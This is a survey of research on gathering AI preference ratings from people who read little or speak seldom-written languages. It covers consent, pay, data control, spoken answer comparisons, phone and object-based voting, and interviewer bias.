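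The participants had limited control over that material. Outside experts listed themes, an AI model generated dialogues about them, and the researchers picked the ambiguous ones. *CALMA* notes that STELA used pre-defined themes. But the moderator asked each community's first group what the themes had missed, and the researchers used the replies when preparing dialogues for the second group. Any rating study could do this. If the second round of questions is identical to the first, the researchers probably asked too late or ignored the answers.

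For people who read little, discussion is more suitable than solitary rating. STELA would still have excluded most of them, because it required fluent English and written preparation. A moderator could replace the written preparation by playing the dialogues aloud at the start of the session. The private second rating is worth keeping, because the most educated person in the room can easily sway the others in a show of hands.

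### Consultation without power

Some critics would say that neither project gave its participants any power. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which involving people makes a product look legitimate while hiding how little they receive or decide. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling images; short-term consultation; and justice, which requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes justice in this sense as communities helping to decide whether and how a model should exist.

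Preference data are particularly open to this criticism. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a company can present cheap rating work as inclusion while giving the raters no influence over the design. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, raise the related danger of co-optation and ask who mainly benefits.

Many of these critics use Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 ranking of forms of public participation by how much power they give the public. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations on the middle rungs, where people give feedback but decide nothing. It argues that consultation may be necessary but is not enough while organisers control the agenda, data and criteria. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that found most participatory AI research informs or consults people without sharing control with them.

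Samiksha and STELA fit that pattern. No developer had to act on Samiksha's results. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues call their process neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, because participants did not have to reach agreement, propose rules or control the materials.

Consultation is sometimes the right tool. A developer who wants to know whether people can follow a spoken answer needs evidence, and a vote would add nothing. Giving a community more power over decisions also takes more time, which Samiksha's civil-society partners did not have. Members of a community may also disagree. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) gives the example of a majority voting for a polluting factory while the people who live beside the site object. Similarly, an association led by fluent readers might approve written materials that half its members cannot use.

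Another response is to give the community some power over the project. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a record that links each contribution to the change it caused and to a test that can be rerun on later versions. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a woman who asks, in mixed Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail, and gets a legal citation in English. In a case like this, the ledger would store the complaint, the fix and a test of whether the next version keeps the improvement. Mushkani would also let named community representatives pause a feature, though only to the extent that the organisation has agreed. The scheme draws on documents from four urban-planning projects and remains largely untested.

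The Collective Intelligence Project has already tried a weaker commitment. It worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as "committed audiences", which promised to take public views into account but were not bound to adopt any of them.

The objection is right about most current practice, but it sets a standard that a rating study cannot meet alone. Fifty Bambara speakers can decide which questions about their lives go into the study, who keeps their recordings, and whether a developer may advertise their approval, even though they will not control a model that people use worldwide. A written and recorded agreement should cover these points and set a date by which the developer will report what it changed.

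### Consent without a form

A conversation can replace a consent form for people who cannot use one. US rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive the signature when participants belong to a community where signing forms is not the norm, the risk is minimal and the researchers document consent in another way. Company studies often fall outside these rules but can follow the same approach. Samiksha and STELA offer little guidance on this, because Samiksha reports ethics approval but no consent terms for the voice notes, and STELA's participants could read. The following procedure rests on general research practice and on what rating requires, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole for preference data.

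1. Write a short script with members of the community, in the language as people speak it. For signers, have a Deaf signer present it in their own sign language. Captions are no substitute.
2. Explain one point at a time: what the person will do, what the study records, who will hear or see it, what the developer will use it for, the pay and how to stop. If an AI system will ask the questions, say so first, which an Indian phone survey failed to do.
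3. Ask the person to explain the main points back. "What will happen to the recording of your voice?" works better than "Do you understand?", which invites a polite yes. If the answer is wrong, explain again. If it is still wrong, do not enrol the person.
4. Ask separately about taking part, being recorded, keeping the recording, training a model on it and sharing it with others. A person can accept the first and refuse the rest.
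5. Record the decision as a spoken or signed statement, stored apart from the ratings. If the person does not want to be recorded, an independent witness can note the decision instead.
6. Leave something the person can use later, such as a voice message or a signed video with a contact number.

Approval from a village leader or a Deaf association can let a project begin, but each person must still be free to refuse. Children need a parent's permission and must also agree themselves. Interviewers should track how often people decline each request. If everyone in a large group agrees to everything, the interviewer may be rushing, or people may believe they will lose the payment if they refuse.

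### Paying for time

*Envisioning Communities* argues for paying participants so that participation does not become extraction. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as work. STELA paid $75 an hour, or $150 in total for the reading and discussion. Samiksha paid workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each rating task. It did not pay the civil-society organisations, but Hamna and colleagues plan to compensate them as the project grows.

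Paying per task disadvantages people who work slowly for reasons they cannot control. At 20 rupees a task, someone who takes five minutes per task earns 240 rupees an hour, while someone who has to hear both answers twice might take ten minutes and earn 120. Paying by the hour avoids this. If a project must pay by the task, it can time a pilot with its slowest group and set the rate from that. The project should also pay participants for time spent on consent, training and travel, and should pay for interpreters from its own budget, not out of the signer's fee.

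Auditors should ask for hourly earnings, because total wages don't show how well people are paid for their time. Karya has paid $3.2 million in wages and signed up about 134,600 people, an average of about $24 each. But one worker it features earned $1,500, and many who signed up may have done hardly any tasks.

Pay must not depend on agreeing to be recorded, or poorer participants will be selling their privacy. For the same reason, people who stop early should be paid for the time they have given. Mushkani also suggests paying contributors again when a developer keeps reusing their test. This would suit prompts that a community wrote, though it can encourage people to exploit the payment scheme.

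### Withdrawal and control of recordings

A voice recording can identify the speaker to neighbours, and a signed video shows the signer's face, whereas a preference recorded only as "A" identifies almost nobody. Removing names from recordings gives little protection. STELA's participants, for example, went by two letters but appeared on video. In a small Deaf community, other members would recognise participants filmed this way at once. Blurring a signer's face also damages the message, because facial expressions carry part of the grammar.

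The simplest way to protect participants is to keep their choices and delete the recordings. If their reasons matter too, a trusted community member can transcribe speech, or another signer can repeat a signed answer with the original signer's permission. A recording should be kept only if the person agreed to a purpose that needs it. Permission to study someone's opinion does not cover training speech synthesis to imitate their voice.

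Withdrawal gets harder over time. Researchers can delete a recording or a rating from their own files within minutes. Once a developer has trained a reward model on the rating, removing its influence may require retraining, and nobody can recall a public dataset from everyone who has copied it. When asking for consent, researchers should therefore tell people the date after which full withdrawal becomes impossible. The European Union's data-protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Someone who agreed by voice should be able to withdraw by voice, using a number or picture card that links them to their files.

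Consent alone does not settle who owns or controls the files, which a developer, a university or a community organisation could hold. The agreement should say who approves new uses and what happens if that body closes. Karya offers hosting within a region to maintain "data sovereignty", but this does not ensure local control, because a company can store recordings in Nairobi and make every decision about them elsewhere.

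Indigenous peoples have developed the clearest rules for collective control of data. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). A community owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is kept, and holds it physically or through a body it trusts. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles, from 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media applies similar ideas to speech recordings through a licence based on guardianship.

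A rating study that follows these rules would seek approval from the community's governing body before recruiting anyone. That body would hold the recordings and lend them to the developer for a stated purpose. Using them for a new model or releasing them publicly would need new approval. A recording could be used only if both the speaker and the community agreed. These rules conflict with the common practice of publishing datasets openly. A project can often reduce the conflict by publishing the prompts, answers and choices and leaving the recordings of voices and faces with the community, provided the community agrees to that release.

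## Presenting model outputs in speech

After a community and a developer have agreed on the questions, raters still have to take in the answers. Playing the answers aloud is the obvious solution for people who hear well but read little, and speech synthesis makes it cheap. But listening changes the task, because raters cannot skim, glance back or see how long an answer will be, and they judge the voice along with the words.

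### The same answers, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared readers' and listeners' judgments of identical answers. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two answers from language models, and left out controversial or offensive material. In a quarter of the pairs, the answers differed in length by at least 449 characters. They used Kokoro, a speech synthesis program, to convert all 200 answers to speech in one neutral voice.

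The team recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned half to read and half to listen. Twelve failed an opening check by preferring a nonsensical answer to a sensible one, which left 94. Each person rated 20 pairs, so each answer got about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners. Both groups received the two answers in each pair one after the other, rated each on PRISM's slider, and then chose A, B or a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it.

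In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating counted as the group's winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner in 53 of the 100 pairs, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

| Measure | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Whole session | 27 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |
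| Average gap between the two ratings when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Extra points for an answer one standard deviation longer | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Reliability in this table is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. By the usual standards, reliability is poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and good or nearly good with about nine, whether they read the answers or listen to them. Listeners' ratings were slightly more reliable than readers', but the difference could be due to chance. Listeners took much longer but found the task no harder.

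Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, but length affected listeners' ratings less. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so its size is uncertain. Both groups also rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Text interfaces can reduce this advantage by showing answers side by side, but spoken answers have to be played one after the other.

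Listeners' ratings of two answers differed less than readers' did, which matters to developers who infer preferences from slider scores. If a developer treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, most of the listeners' stated preferences would be discarded, because their median gap was 20 points when they chose a winner. The median for readers was 34, so most of their choices would be kept. Developers can avoid this problem by asking people directly which answer they prefer.

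### What near-chance agreement can and cannot show

Noise among raters could produce agreement near 53% between readers and listeners even if hearing an answer instead of reading it made no difference to people's preferences. On 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split each group in half at random and compared the winners. Halves of the reading group agreed on 54% of winners, and halves of the listening group on 56%.

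Each half in this comparison had only four or five raters per answer, and two full groups of nine would probably agree more often. Raters also agreed less on these 30 prompts, where the full reading group's reliability was 0.45, compared with 0.74 on all 100. The 53% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A second group of readers rating all 100 pairs would have shown how much of the disagreement came from modality. If the two reading groups had picked the same winner in 70 pairs, for instance, modality would explain much of the drop to 53.

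The ratings have a reliability near 0.8 but do not consistently identify the better answer in a pair, because the ICC covers all 200 answers together. Raters may agree that both answers about camels are good and both answers about taxes are poor, which raises the ICC, and still disagree about which camel answer is better. Preference training depends on the choice within each pair, so an auditor should ask how reliably raters make that choice as well as how reliably they score answers.

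The evidence that modality matters on some prompts is better. Broukhim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the individual ratings and found no overall shift between reading and listening. The model fitted much better when they let the effect of modality vary by prompt (p < 0.001). The typical shift was about 13 points in the gap between the two answers, but the study cannot establish how often modality changes which answer people prefer.

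The largest reversals suggest how this happens. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts to one with a single fact, by 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer answer "went off course". In another pair, one answer ended with invented dialogue. Readers barely marked it down, presumably because they could skip the extra text, but listeners gave it 34 points and the other answer 75. These are extreme cases from a set of 100, so a repeat would probably find smaller differences.

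### Answers written for the ear

The models in PRISM wrote answers to be read on a screen. An earlier study, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), examined what people dislike about hearing such text. GPT-4 answered 80 everyday questions, and the same annotators rated its answers in text and in synthetic speech on scales from 0 to 2. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy were the same in both formats. The rating for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. Nearly all the complaints about length and information were that answers were too long or gave too much information.

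That seems to conflict with Broukhim's finding that listeners still rated longer answers somewhat higher. But Cho and colleagues asked about length separately, and a listener can find an answer too long and still prefer it because it is more useful.

Cho and colleagues then collected just over 20,000 comparisons from 71 annotators, who heard both answers in full and never saw the text. The researchers had generated the answers with several models and different instructions, so that some suited speech much better than others. They trained two small open models, Falcon and OLMo, on these comparisons. With added instructions and examples, the trained models' answers beat or tied with the original models' answers about three-quarters of the time. *SDiaReward* (2026) builds on this idea with a reward model that learns from both the sound and the words of 11,000 pairs of spoken conversations.

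Prompting can achieve some of the improvement without training. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules from radio journalism: use simple words, give each idea its own sentence, put the subject first, and avoid strings of names and numbers. They also told it to leave out lists and brackets, and to stop after three to five steps and ask whether the user wants more. GPT-4's answers shrank from an average of 182 words to 37, or from 69 seconds to 14 at the speed of Kokoro's voice.

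Shortening an answer can make it worse. Falcon's most successful version wrote slightly longer answers than the original model. When someone asked which nation had once colonised Goa, it replied only "Portugal" and lost to a fuller answer from GPT-4. Cutting advice about a child's fever could remove the warning about when to go to a clinic. Rewriting can also erase the difference that a study is meant to test, for example if one answer's only advantage was its detail. A fluent speaker should compare the spoken versions with the originals before anyone rates them.

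### How the voice affects the choice

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) show that people strongly prefer some voices to others even when the words are identical. They collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech synthesis systems from 1,915 native speakers of ten Indian languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS won 70% of its comparisons, while Indic F5, an open-source system, won 19%. Expressiveness and intelligibility predicted people's choices best. Background noise mattered less, probably because most systems produced little of it.

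If a study used the best of these systems for one answer and the worst for the other, the difference in voices could determine the result. The effect on judgments of content would probably be smaller than these figures, because Anand's raters were judging speech. But listeners don't completely separate content from speech. Broukhim's listeners rated sound quality on a separate slider, and those who gave a recording a higher quality score also rated its content higher, by about 8 points per standard deviation. Part of this link may exist because people who like an answer think it sounds better.

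Both answers should be read in the same voice, not just by the same synthesis system. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested eight voices from each of six commercial systems. Voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did. The wording of the question also changed the ranking. One system, Rime, had a 68% chance of beating an average system when listeners chose the voice that sounded more human, but only 49% when they chose the one they would rather talk to. A study of answers should therefore ask which answer would help more, not which sounds better.

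Many languages have few good synthetic voices. Only two of the seven systems in the Indian study covered all ten languages, and a mainly oral language such as Bambara is likely to have fewer options. A native speaker can record the answers instead, as long as the same person reads both. In Girard's second experiment, listeners preferred a human actor to a synthetic voice in 64% of trials, so pairing a human recording with a synthetic one would bias the comparison. The speaker should not know which answer the developer hopes will win, because they may read that answer more warmly.

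### Listeners who read little

Everyone in Broukhim's controlled experiment could read. Listeners heard the answers but read the earlier conversation on a screen, and 44% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of modality among readers but provides little evidence about low-literacy users, who might remember, follow or want different things. Anand's raters also saw each sentence in writing. The main thing missing from this research is a comparison between literate and low-literacy listeners who hear the same answers. Broukhim and colleagues have published their recordings, so English-speaking adults with low literacy could rate the same pairs, with the earlier conversation played aloud.

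Research on memory gives some idea of how much users will remember of an output they hear. Nitrini (2008), in *Immediate recall of short stories depends on educational level*, had 363 Brazilian adults listen once to each of two short stories and retell them. Each story had 23 details, such as the cement that a truck was carrying. The 23 participants who could not read recalled 5.7 details on average, and the rest recalled 9.6. The non-readers were about 11 years older, but across the whole sample schooling predicted the scores and age did not.

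Retelling a story is harder than choosing an answer, and Nitrini suggests that the non-readers may have followed the general meaning without storing each detail. Non-readers did as well as readers in an earlier memory test that presented the items three times, which is a good reason to offer replays to everyone.

Some people find listening difficult too. In *Oral language comprehension of young adults with low-level reading comprehension*, Bar-Kochva, Vágvölgyi and colleagues (2023) tested 32 Germans aged 16 to 19 who read below the level expected of sixth-graders. After hearing two stories once, they answered 6.3 of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would give 5. They also had trouble with the order of events in sentences such as "When the rain stopped, they went for a walk". More than half spoke another language at home, which may explain part of the result. They still read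 poorly after at least nine years in school, so they may have more trouble with language than adults who never had the chance to learn to read.

People who can read generally understand speech about as well as text. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies and found no reliable difference overall. Readers did better than listeners when they set their own pace or had to draw inferences, and comparing two pieces of advice often requires inference. Being able to pause and replay gives listeners some control over the pace.

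The second answer may also have a larger advantage among people with little schooling. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments in telephone surveys, where interviewers read out two options. Order mostly favoured the second option, especially when the question was hard to follow and the respondent had little education.

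Playing each answer first for half the listeners balances the bias toward the last answer but does not recover the information lost to it. Suppose listeners pick the last answer regardless of content in 30% of comparisons, and otherwise prefer A 70% of the time. A then wins 79% of comparisons when it comes last and 49% when it comes first. The average is 64%, which reduces A's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale from 0.85 to 0.58. A 30-point gap between the two orders, as in this example, is a sign that the answers are too long or too hard to remember.

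### Running a comparison by ear

The following procedure combines methods from these studies with inferences about what would work for people who read little. Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure with low-literacy users.

1. Write both answers for listening, following the same rules. Have a native speaker check that each answer keeps its facts and warnings.
2. Keep each answer to about 50 words, or 20 seconds, in the first pilot. Ask a few participants to retell both answers in their own words. If they can describe only the second, shorten them further.
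3. Use one voice for both answers, at the same volume. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn that differences in loudness, or in how much people like a speaker, can distort ratings. To learn whether the result depends on the voice, play the same pairs to other raters in a second voice.
4. Play the user's question aloud too, in a different voice. When Broukhim and colleagues played whole conversations in a single voice, 10 of 22 raters gave nearly the same score to everything. With two voices, only 2 of 23 did. The groups were small, but a second voice costs little.
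5. Let the rater set the volume and try two practice pairs. Name the answers by colours or objects, because "A" and "B" assume that people know letters.
6. Play both answers to the end before accepting a choice, and give half the raters each order. Record the order so that an analyst can compare how often an answer wins in each position.
7. Offer a replay of either answer. Broukhim's listeners went back to the first answer in 23% of pairs. If nobody in a session asks for a replay, people may not know that they can, or may feel embarrassed to ask.
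8. Ask for the overall choice before any detailed questions, and do not let later questions change it. Anand and colleagues locked the first choice for this reason. Raters can answer aloud or press a coloured button, and should be able to choose "the same" or "neither".
9. Include a check item that works by ear. It can pair a sensible answer with nonsense, or use a recording that tells the listener to choose it, as Girard and colleagues did. After a failure, check the sound, explain the task again and try a second item before excluding anyone, since the rater may have misheard or misunderstood.

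Sessions should be shorter than the ones in these studies. Listeners in Broukhim's study needed 47 minutes for 20 pairs, even though they read the earlier conversation themselves. Limiting a first session to ten pairs would leave time for practice and replays.

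## Collecting spoken answers from adults who read little or whose language is seldom written

After hearing two answers, a rater has to register a choice. This can take as little as one word or one key press, but raters may have to remember a menu, learn a scale or state an opinion in front of their relatives. The evidence below favours having a person explain the task, playing the answers from a recording, and letting the rater choose silently with a key or an object.

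### Six ways to get an answer

*User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2014) reviews research on phones and computers for adults who read little, much of it from India. The table combines that review with the studies below. If nobody has tested a method for collecting preferences, its entry is an inference.

| Method | Memory | Schooling | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
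| Interviewer | Low, since the interviewer can repeat things | Low | The interviewer hears everything, and the household may too |
| Automated phone menu | Low with two or three keys, high with menus inside menus | The rater must know numerals | A key press is silent |
| AI caller | Low if it repeats the question when asked | Low if it understands the dialect | No human interviewer, but people nearby hear the answers |
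| Picture scale | Low, since the options stay in view | The rater must learn what each step means | Pointing is silent, but the interviewer sees it |
| Placing or sorting objects | Low, since an object stands for each answer | Low for placing a token, higher for sorting by an abstract quality | Silent, and a closed box can hide the choice |
| Group discussion | Low, since others help to recall the answers | Low, though educated speakers may dominate | None within the group |

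A human interviewer makes few mistakes in recording what people say. In one Indian trial that Medhi Thies describes, health workers reported data by talking to a live operator, sending text messages or filling in electronic forms. The operator made only one error in the whole trial, and the error rate was about a tenth of that of the other methods, but reporting this way took 1.43 times as long. In another trial, low-income job seekers answered the same survey through an automated menu and through an operator. The menu had an error rate of 4%, with no errors on multiple-choice questions, so it should record a choice between two answers about as reliably as a person would. But these figures cover only people who finished both surveys, and a live operator had introduced the automated call.

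Menus with several levels are difficult to use. Researchers in Bangalore asked 60 people to find items in either a single text-free list or a text-free menu four levels deep. The participants who read least gave more than twice as many correct responses with the list, in half the time. A rating call should therefore offer the choices immediately after the answers, with no submenus.

Trials have had mixed results on whether people should speak their choice or press a key. In a trial in India, more people completed tasks with keys. In another, in Botswana, there was no difference in completion, but people preferred keys. In Pakistan, people with little schooling did better by speaking, although they said they preferred keys. When they did not understand the system, they stopped speaking because they were afraid of showing their confusion in public, but they could keep trying keys discreetly.

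In a crowded home, other people can overhear spoken answers. Medhi Thies describes a woman who was too shy to speak to a phone system because her in-laws were listening outside the room. Replacing a human interviewer with an AI caller doesn't prevent this. If a study cannot arrange a private place, pressing keys to answer protects people better than speaking.

In a study of 200 people, hand-drawn pictures conveyed health information better than photographs, which contain distracting details, or icons, which can be too abstract. But a clear drawing of a sick child is easier to understand than a row of drawings that represents degrees of approval. Medhi Thies cites a recommendation to avoid Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", because their steps are abstract. Replacing the words with smiley faces, as researchers often do with children, keeps the same steps.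 Asking people which of two answers is better avoids the scale.

Interviewers can use objects instead of pictures. The interviewer touches a cup while the first answer plays and a spoon during the second, and the rater puts a stone beside the object for the better answer. Sorting several answers into piles such as "honest" and "polite" is harder. Schooling affects how people group objects by abstract categories, so an unexpected pile may reflect unfamiliarity with the task rather than an unusual opinion.

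A study that counts preferences needs to follow group discussion with a private vote, as in STELA. Outspoken onlookers can also influence an individual interview in a public place, so Medhi Thies advises interviewing one person at a time.

### What voice forums show about choosing by phone

Voice forums are phone services on which callers record messages and listen to other people's. *Avaaj Otalo* (Patel, Chittamuru and colleagues, 2010) followed one for seven months in Gujarat, where farmers used it to ask and answer questions about crops. It began with 51 users, and 19 of the 45 whose background is known had eight years of schooling or less. Callers could give commands by voice or by key. They used keys more often than voice in every week of the trial, and everyone interviewed preferred keys. This was probably partly because the speech recognition software had been trained on American English.

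Input errors per call did not fall over the seven months. Vashistha and Raza report in *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* that callers did make fewer mistakes with experience on Polly, a much larger entertainment service in Pakistan. A one-session study cannot rely on such learning.

A few enthusiasts can also dominate an open phone line. Ten people made more than 80% of the calls to Avaaj Otalo. All the participants were men, because the organisers had difficulty finding women farmers with their own phones. A study that collects preferences this way should limit the number of ratings per caller and lend phones to people who have none.

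Sangeet Swara, a free Indian phone service for sharing songs, poems and jokes, came closer to collecting preferences (Vashistha, 2019, *Social Computing for Social Good in Low-Resource Environments*). Callers who chose to listen heard a recording's current rank and then the recording, which lasted about a minute at most. They had to press one key for "like" or another for "dislike", and could do so before the recording ended. Each caller could vote once on each recording. In eleven weeks, 1,521 people called and cast almost 140,000 votes, 71% of them dislikes.

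Sangeet Swara ranked songs by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of votes that were likes. This gives a lower score to songs with few votes, so a song with 9 likes out of 10 scores 0.60, while one with 80 out of 100 scores 0.71. Ranking by the share alone would have put a song with one like and no dislikes at the top. A separate formula decided what callers heard next. It favoured well-liked recordings but lowered a recording's priority with each vote, so that callers would also hear new ones.

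To check the ranking, three researchers listened to 20 pairs of songs without knowing their ranks. When a pair contained one song from the top 20 and one from the bottom 10, most of the researchers agreed with the callers in nine cases out of ten. When the second song came from the middle of the ranking, most agreed with the callers in six cases out of ten, which is close to chance, though the researchers often disagreed with one another about those pairs. The callers' votes separated good recordings from bad ones, but there is little evidence that they captured the finer differences that preference training often needs.

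The votes also reflected more than the quality of the recordings. Women had made 40% of the top 50 recordings but only 2% of a random sample, and 94% of callers who gave their gender were men. Vashistha links the women's high rankings to the special attention and flirting they received. Callers also heard each recording's rank before it played, so they knew what others thought of it. And because nobody could move on without voting, some callers apparently pressed any key to hear the next song. A preference study should hide other people's votes and let raters skip recordings.

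Sangeet Swara shows that large numbers of people can judge recordings without reading anything, but not that people with little schooling can, since 80% of callers who reported their education had reached at least high school. The service also depended on free calls, and use died out within four weeks when callers had to pay.

In *Gurgaon Idol*, Koradia, Aggarwal and colleagues (2013) tested pairwise comparison for a singing competition run by a community radio station near Delhi. Seventeen listeners tried voting by phone in two ways, giving a single song a thumbs up or down and choosing the better of two songs. All but one could use both. One man preferred pairs because calling a song bad felt impolite. A woman who preferred thumbs had given every song a thumbs up, yet she picked winners when she heard songs in pairs. Comparisons can therefore reveal preferences that politeness hides. Another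 20 listeners tried choosing among four songs, and all complained that it was difficult, mainly because they forgot the first ones.

In the real competition, only 10 of the 109 callers who were offered pairs of songs voted. Koradia and colleagues phoned 47 callers who had not voted in either format. Eighteen blamed a fault in the system, but the logs showed they had hung up during the instructions. Nine had liked none of the songs, mostly because of poor sound. Seven had pressed a key before all the songs had played, which the system ignored. Shorter instructions, a "neither" option and a spoken reply to early key presses might have kept many of these callers.

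To measure how much help people need, the same team asked 40 listeners to record their name, age and a song or poem by phone. Seventeen managed it on their first call after hearing recorded instructions, and four more did so after calling again. Thirteen succeeded after someone explained the task in conversation, and the last six needed help in person. Recording a message is harder than choosing between two songs, but the result is still a good reason to have a person introduce the session, even if a machine collects the choices.

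### Maurya's survey of 315 women

The newest evidence on AI callers comes from *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026). In late 2025, 21 local volunteers surveyed 315 married women in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, in northern India. Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. Each volunteer used one of six formats with 15 women. All the formats had the same ten questions, which started with age and education and ended with periods, contraception and who decides whether to have another child.

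| Format | Women | Mean completion |
|---|---|---|
| Paper questionnaire, read aloud by a volunteer | 60 | 46% |
| Web form on a phone, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Synthetic voice on a web page, answers by tapping | 45 | 68% |
| Phone call with a synthetic voice, spoken answers | 60 | 74% |
| AI caller with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that women could skip | 45 | 83% |
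| The same, with local forms of address and sounds of listening such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

Mean completion is the average share of the ten questions that women answered. The share of women who finished was much lower, with only 86 of the 315 answering the last question. Some differences in mean completion may be due to chance. There was no significant difference between paper and web forms, between the two plain voice formats, or between the two adapted AI callers. The clearer gains came from moving to a voice format and then from making the caller more respectful and patient.

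The paper format's completion rate of 46%, the lowest of the formats, is weak evidence about literacy, because a volunteer read the questions to the women and wrote down their answers. Many women may have been unwilling to discuss contraception face to face with a local volunteer. If so, the phone formats had higher completion rates partly because they gave women more privacy.

Maurya did not assign women to formats at random, and three or four volunteers used each format, so a friendly volunteer or an unusual village could have raised a format's score. Maurya found no statistically significant differences between volunteers who used the same format, but 15 women per volunteer is too few to rule such differences out.

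The study measured whether women answered, not whether they answered truthfully. The adapted callers reassured women who hesitated, which may have helped some of them say what they thought and pushed others to give any answer at all. Maurya acknowledges that higher completion does not necessarily mean better data.

The ethical problems are more serious. The study had no formal approval from an ethics board, despite its intimate questions. Women agreed aloud to take part and heard that they could skip questions or stop, but nobody told them or the community health workers who helped design the calls that the caller was an AI system. Maurya's reason was that, without extra training, explaining AI might confuse people with little experience of it. But women who don't know what they are talking to cannot properly consent to it. The 89% may also not hold once they do know, which Maurya plans to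 test.

The survey suggests that an AI caller can keep women with little schooling talking through short factual questions. Comparing two answers is harder, and nobody appears to have run the same test with comparisons. The only other recent evidence is a small study of 15 low-income participants in India. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a voice assistant suited such users better than a form-based app, but the task was to find information about welfare schemes.

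### When people choose what the interviewer seems to want

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how strongly people favour an interviewer's own product. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite university. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She said one phone used "my new player".

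Although the two clips were identical, men across all groups preferred the interviewer's phone by 103 to 41, or 2.5 to 1, and 56 saw no difference. The preference was strongest among drivers questioned by a foreign interviewer through a translator, who favoured her phone by 35 to 7. With a local interviewer, drivers favoured her phone by 19 to 9. Students favoured the interviewer's phone by 25 to 11 when she was foreign and by 24 to 14 when she was local.

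A developer who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the 35-to-7 result would get a score gap of 1.6 between two identical clips, nearly twice the gap for an answer that really wins 70% of its comparisons.

In the second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 38 of 50 drivers preferred the better one and 4 the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said that the worse clip used her player, 19 preferred the better clip and 27 the worse one. When the local interviewer made the same claim, 29 preferred the better clip and 18 the worse one. Two teams running this study with different interviewers could therefore have reported opposite results.

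Asking people for their reasons would not have exposed the problem. Men who had watched identical clips praised the interviewer's version for its frame rate, smoother colours or better background. Dell and colleagues think many of them sincerely believed they saw a difference. A detailed spoken explanation is therefore weak evidence that a preference is real.

The experiment has limits. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. The drivers who met the foreign interviewer also met a translator, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The cue was also unusually blunt. In most preference studies both answers come from the same developer, so a rater who wants to please has no obvious answer to favour, but the risk returns when one answer comes from a rival's model.

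There seems to be little direct follow-up. *You Can Always Do Better!* (Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues, 2018) studied social proof, meaning the effect of learning other people's opinions. Showing raters that others have criticised an answer might make them franker, but it could also pull them towards the critics' view, so it is risky when the aim is to learn the raters' own preferences. A phone survey in India, *Does matching interviewer and respondent gender improve data quality*, found that men did not report significantly different social attitudes to male and female interviewers. This is mildly reassuring about the interviewer's gender, but it does not show whether the interviewer's wealth, education or foreignness affects answers.

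People's stated preferences can also differ from their behaviour when there is no product to praise. Vashistha and Raza describe a trial in which 305 Gujarati farmers could hear farming tips voiced by scientists or by other farmers. In practice the farmers preferred hearing their peers, but in interviews they said they preferred the scientists, which was the more respectable answer.

Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product, be as similar to participants as possible, and rely more on facts than on opinions. Preference studies have to collect opinions, but researchers can hire interviewers from the community, hide from them which model wrote which answer, and play recordings of both answers. Medhi Thies also describes the "Bollywood" method, which makes the task part of a dramatic story about the participant. This has helped reserved people in South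 Asia express criticism.

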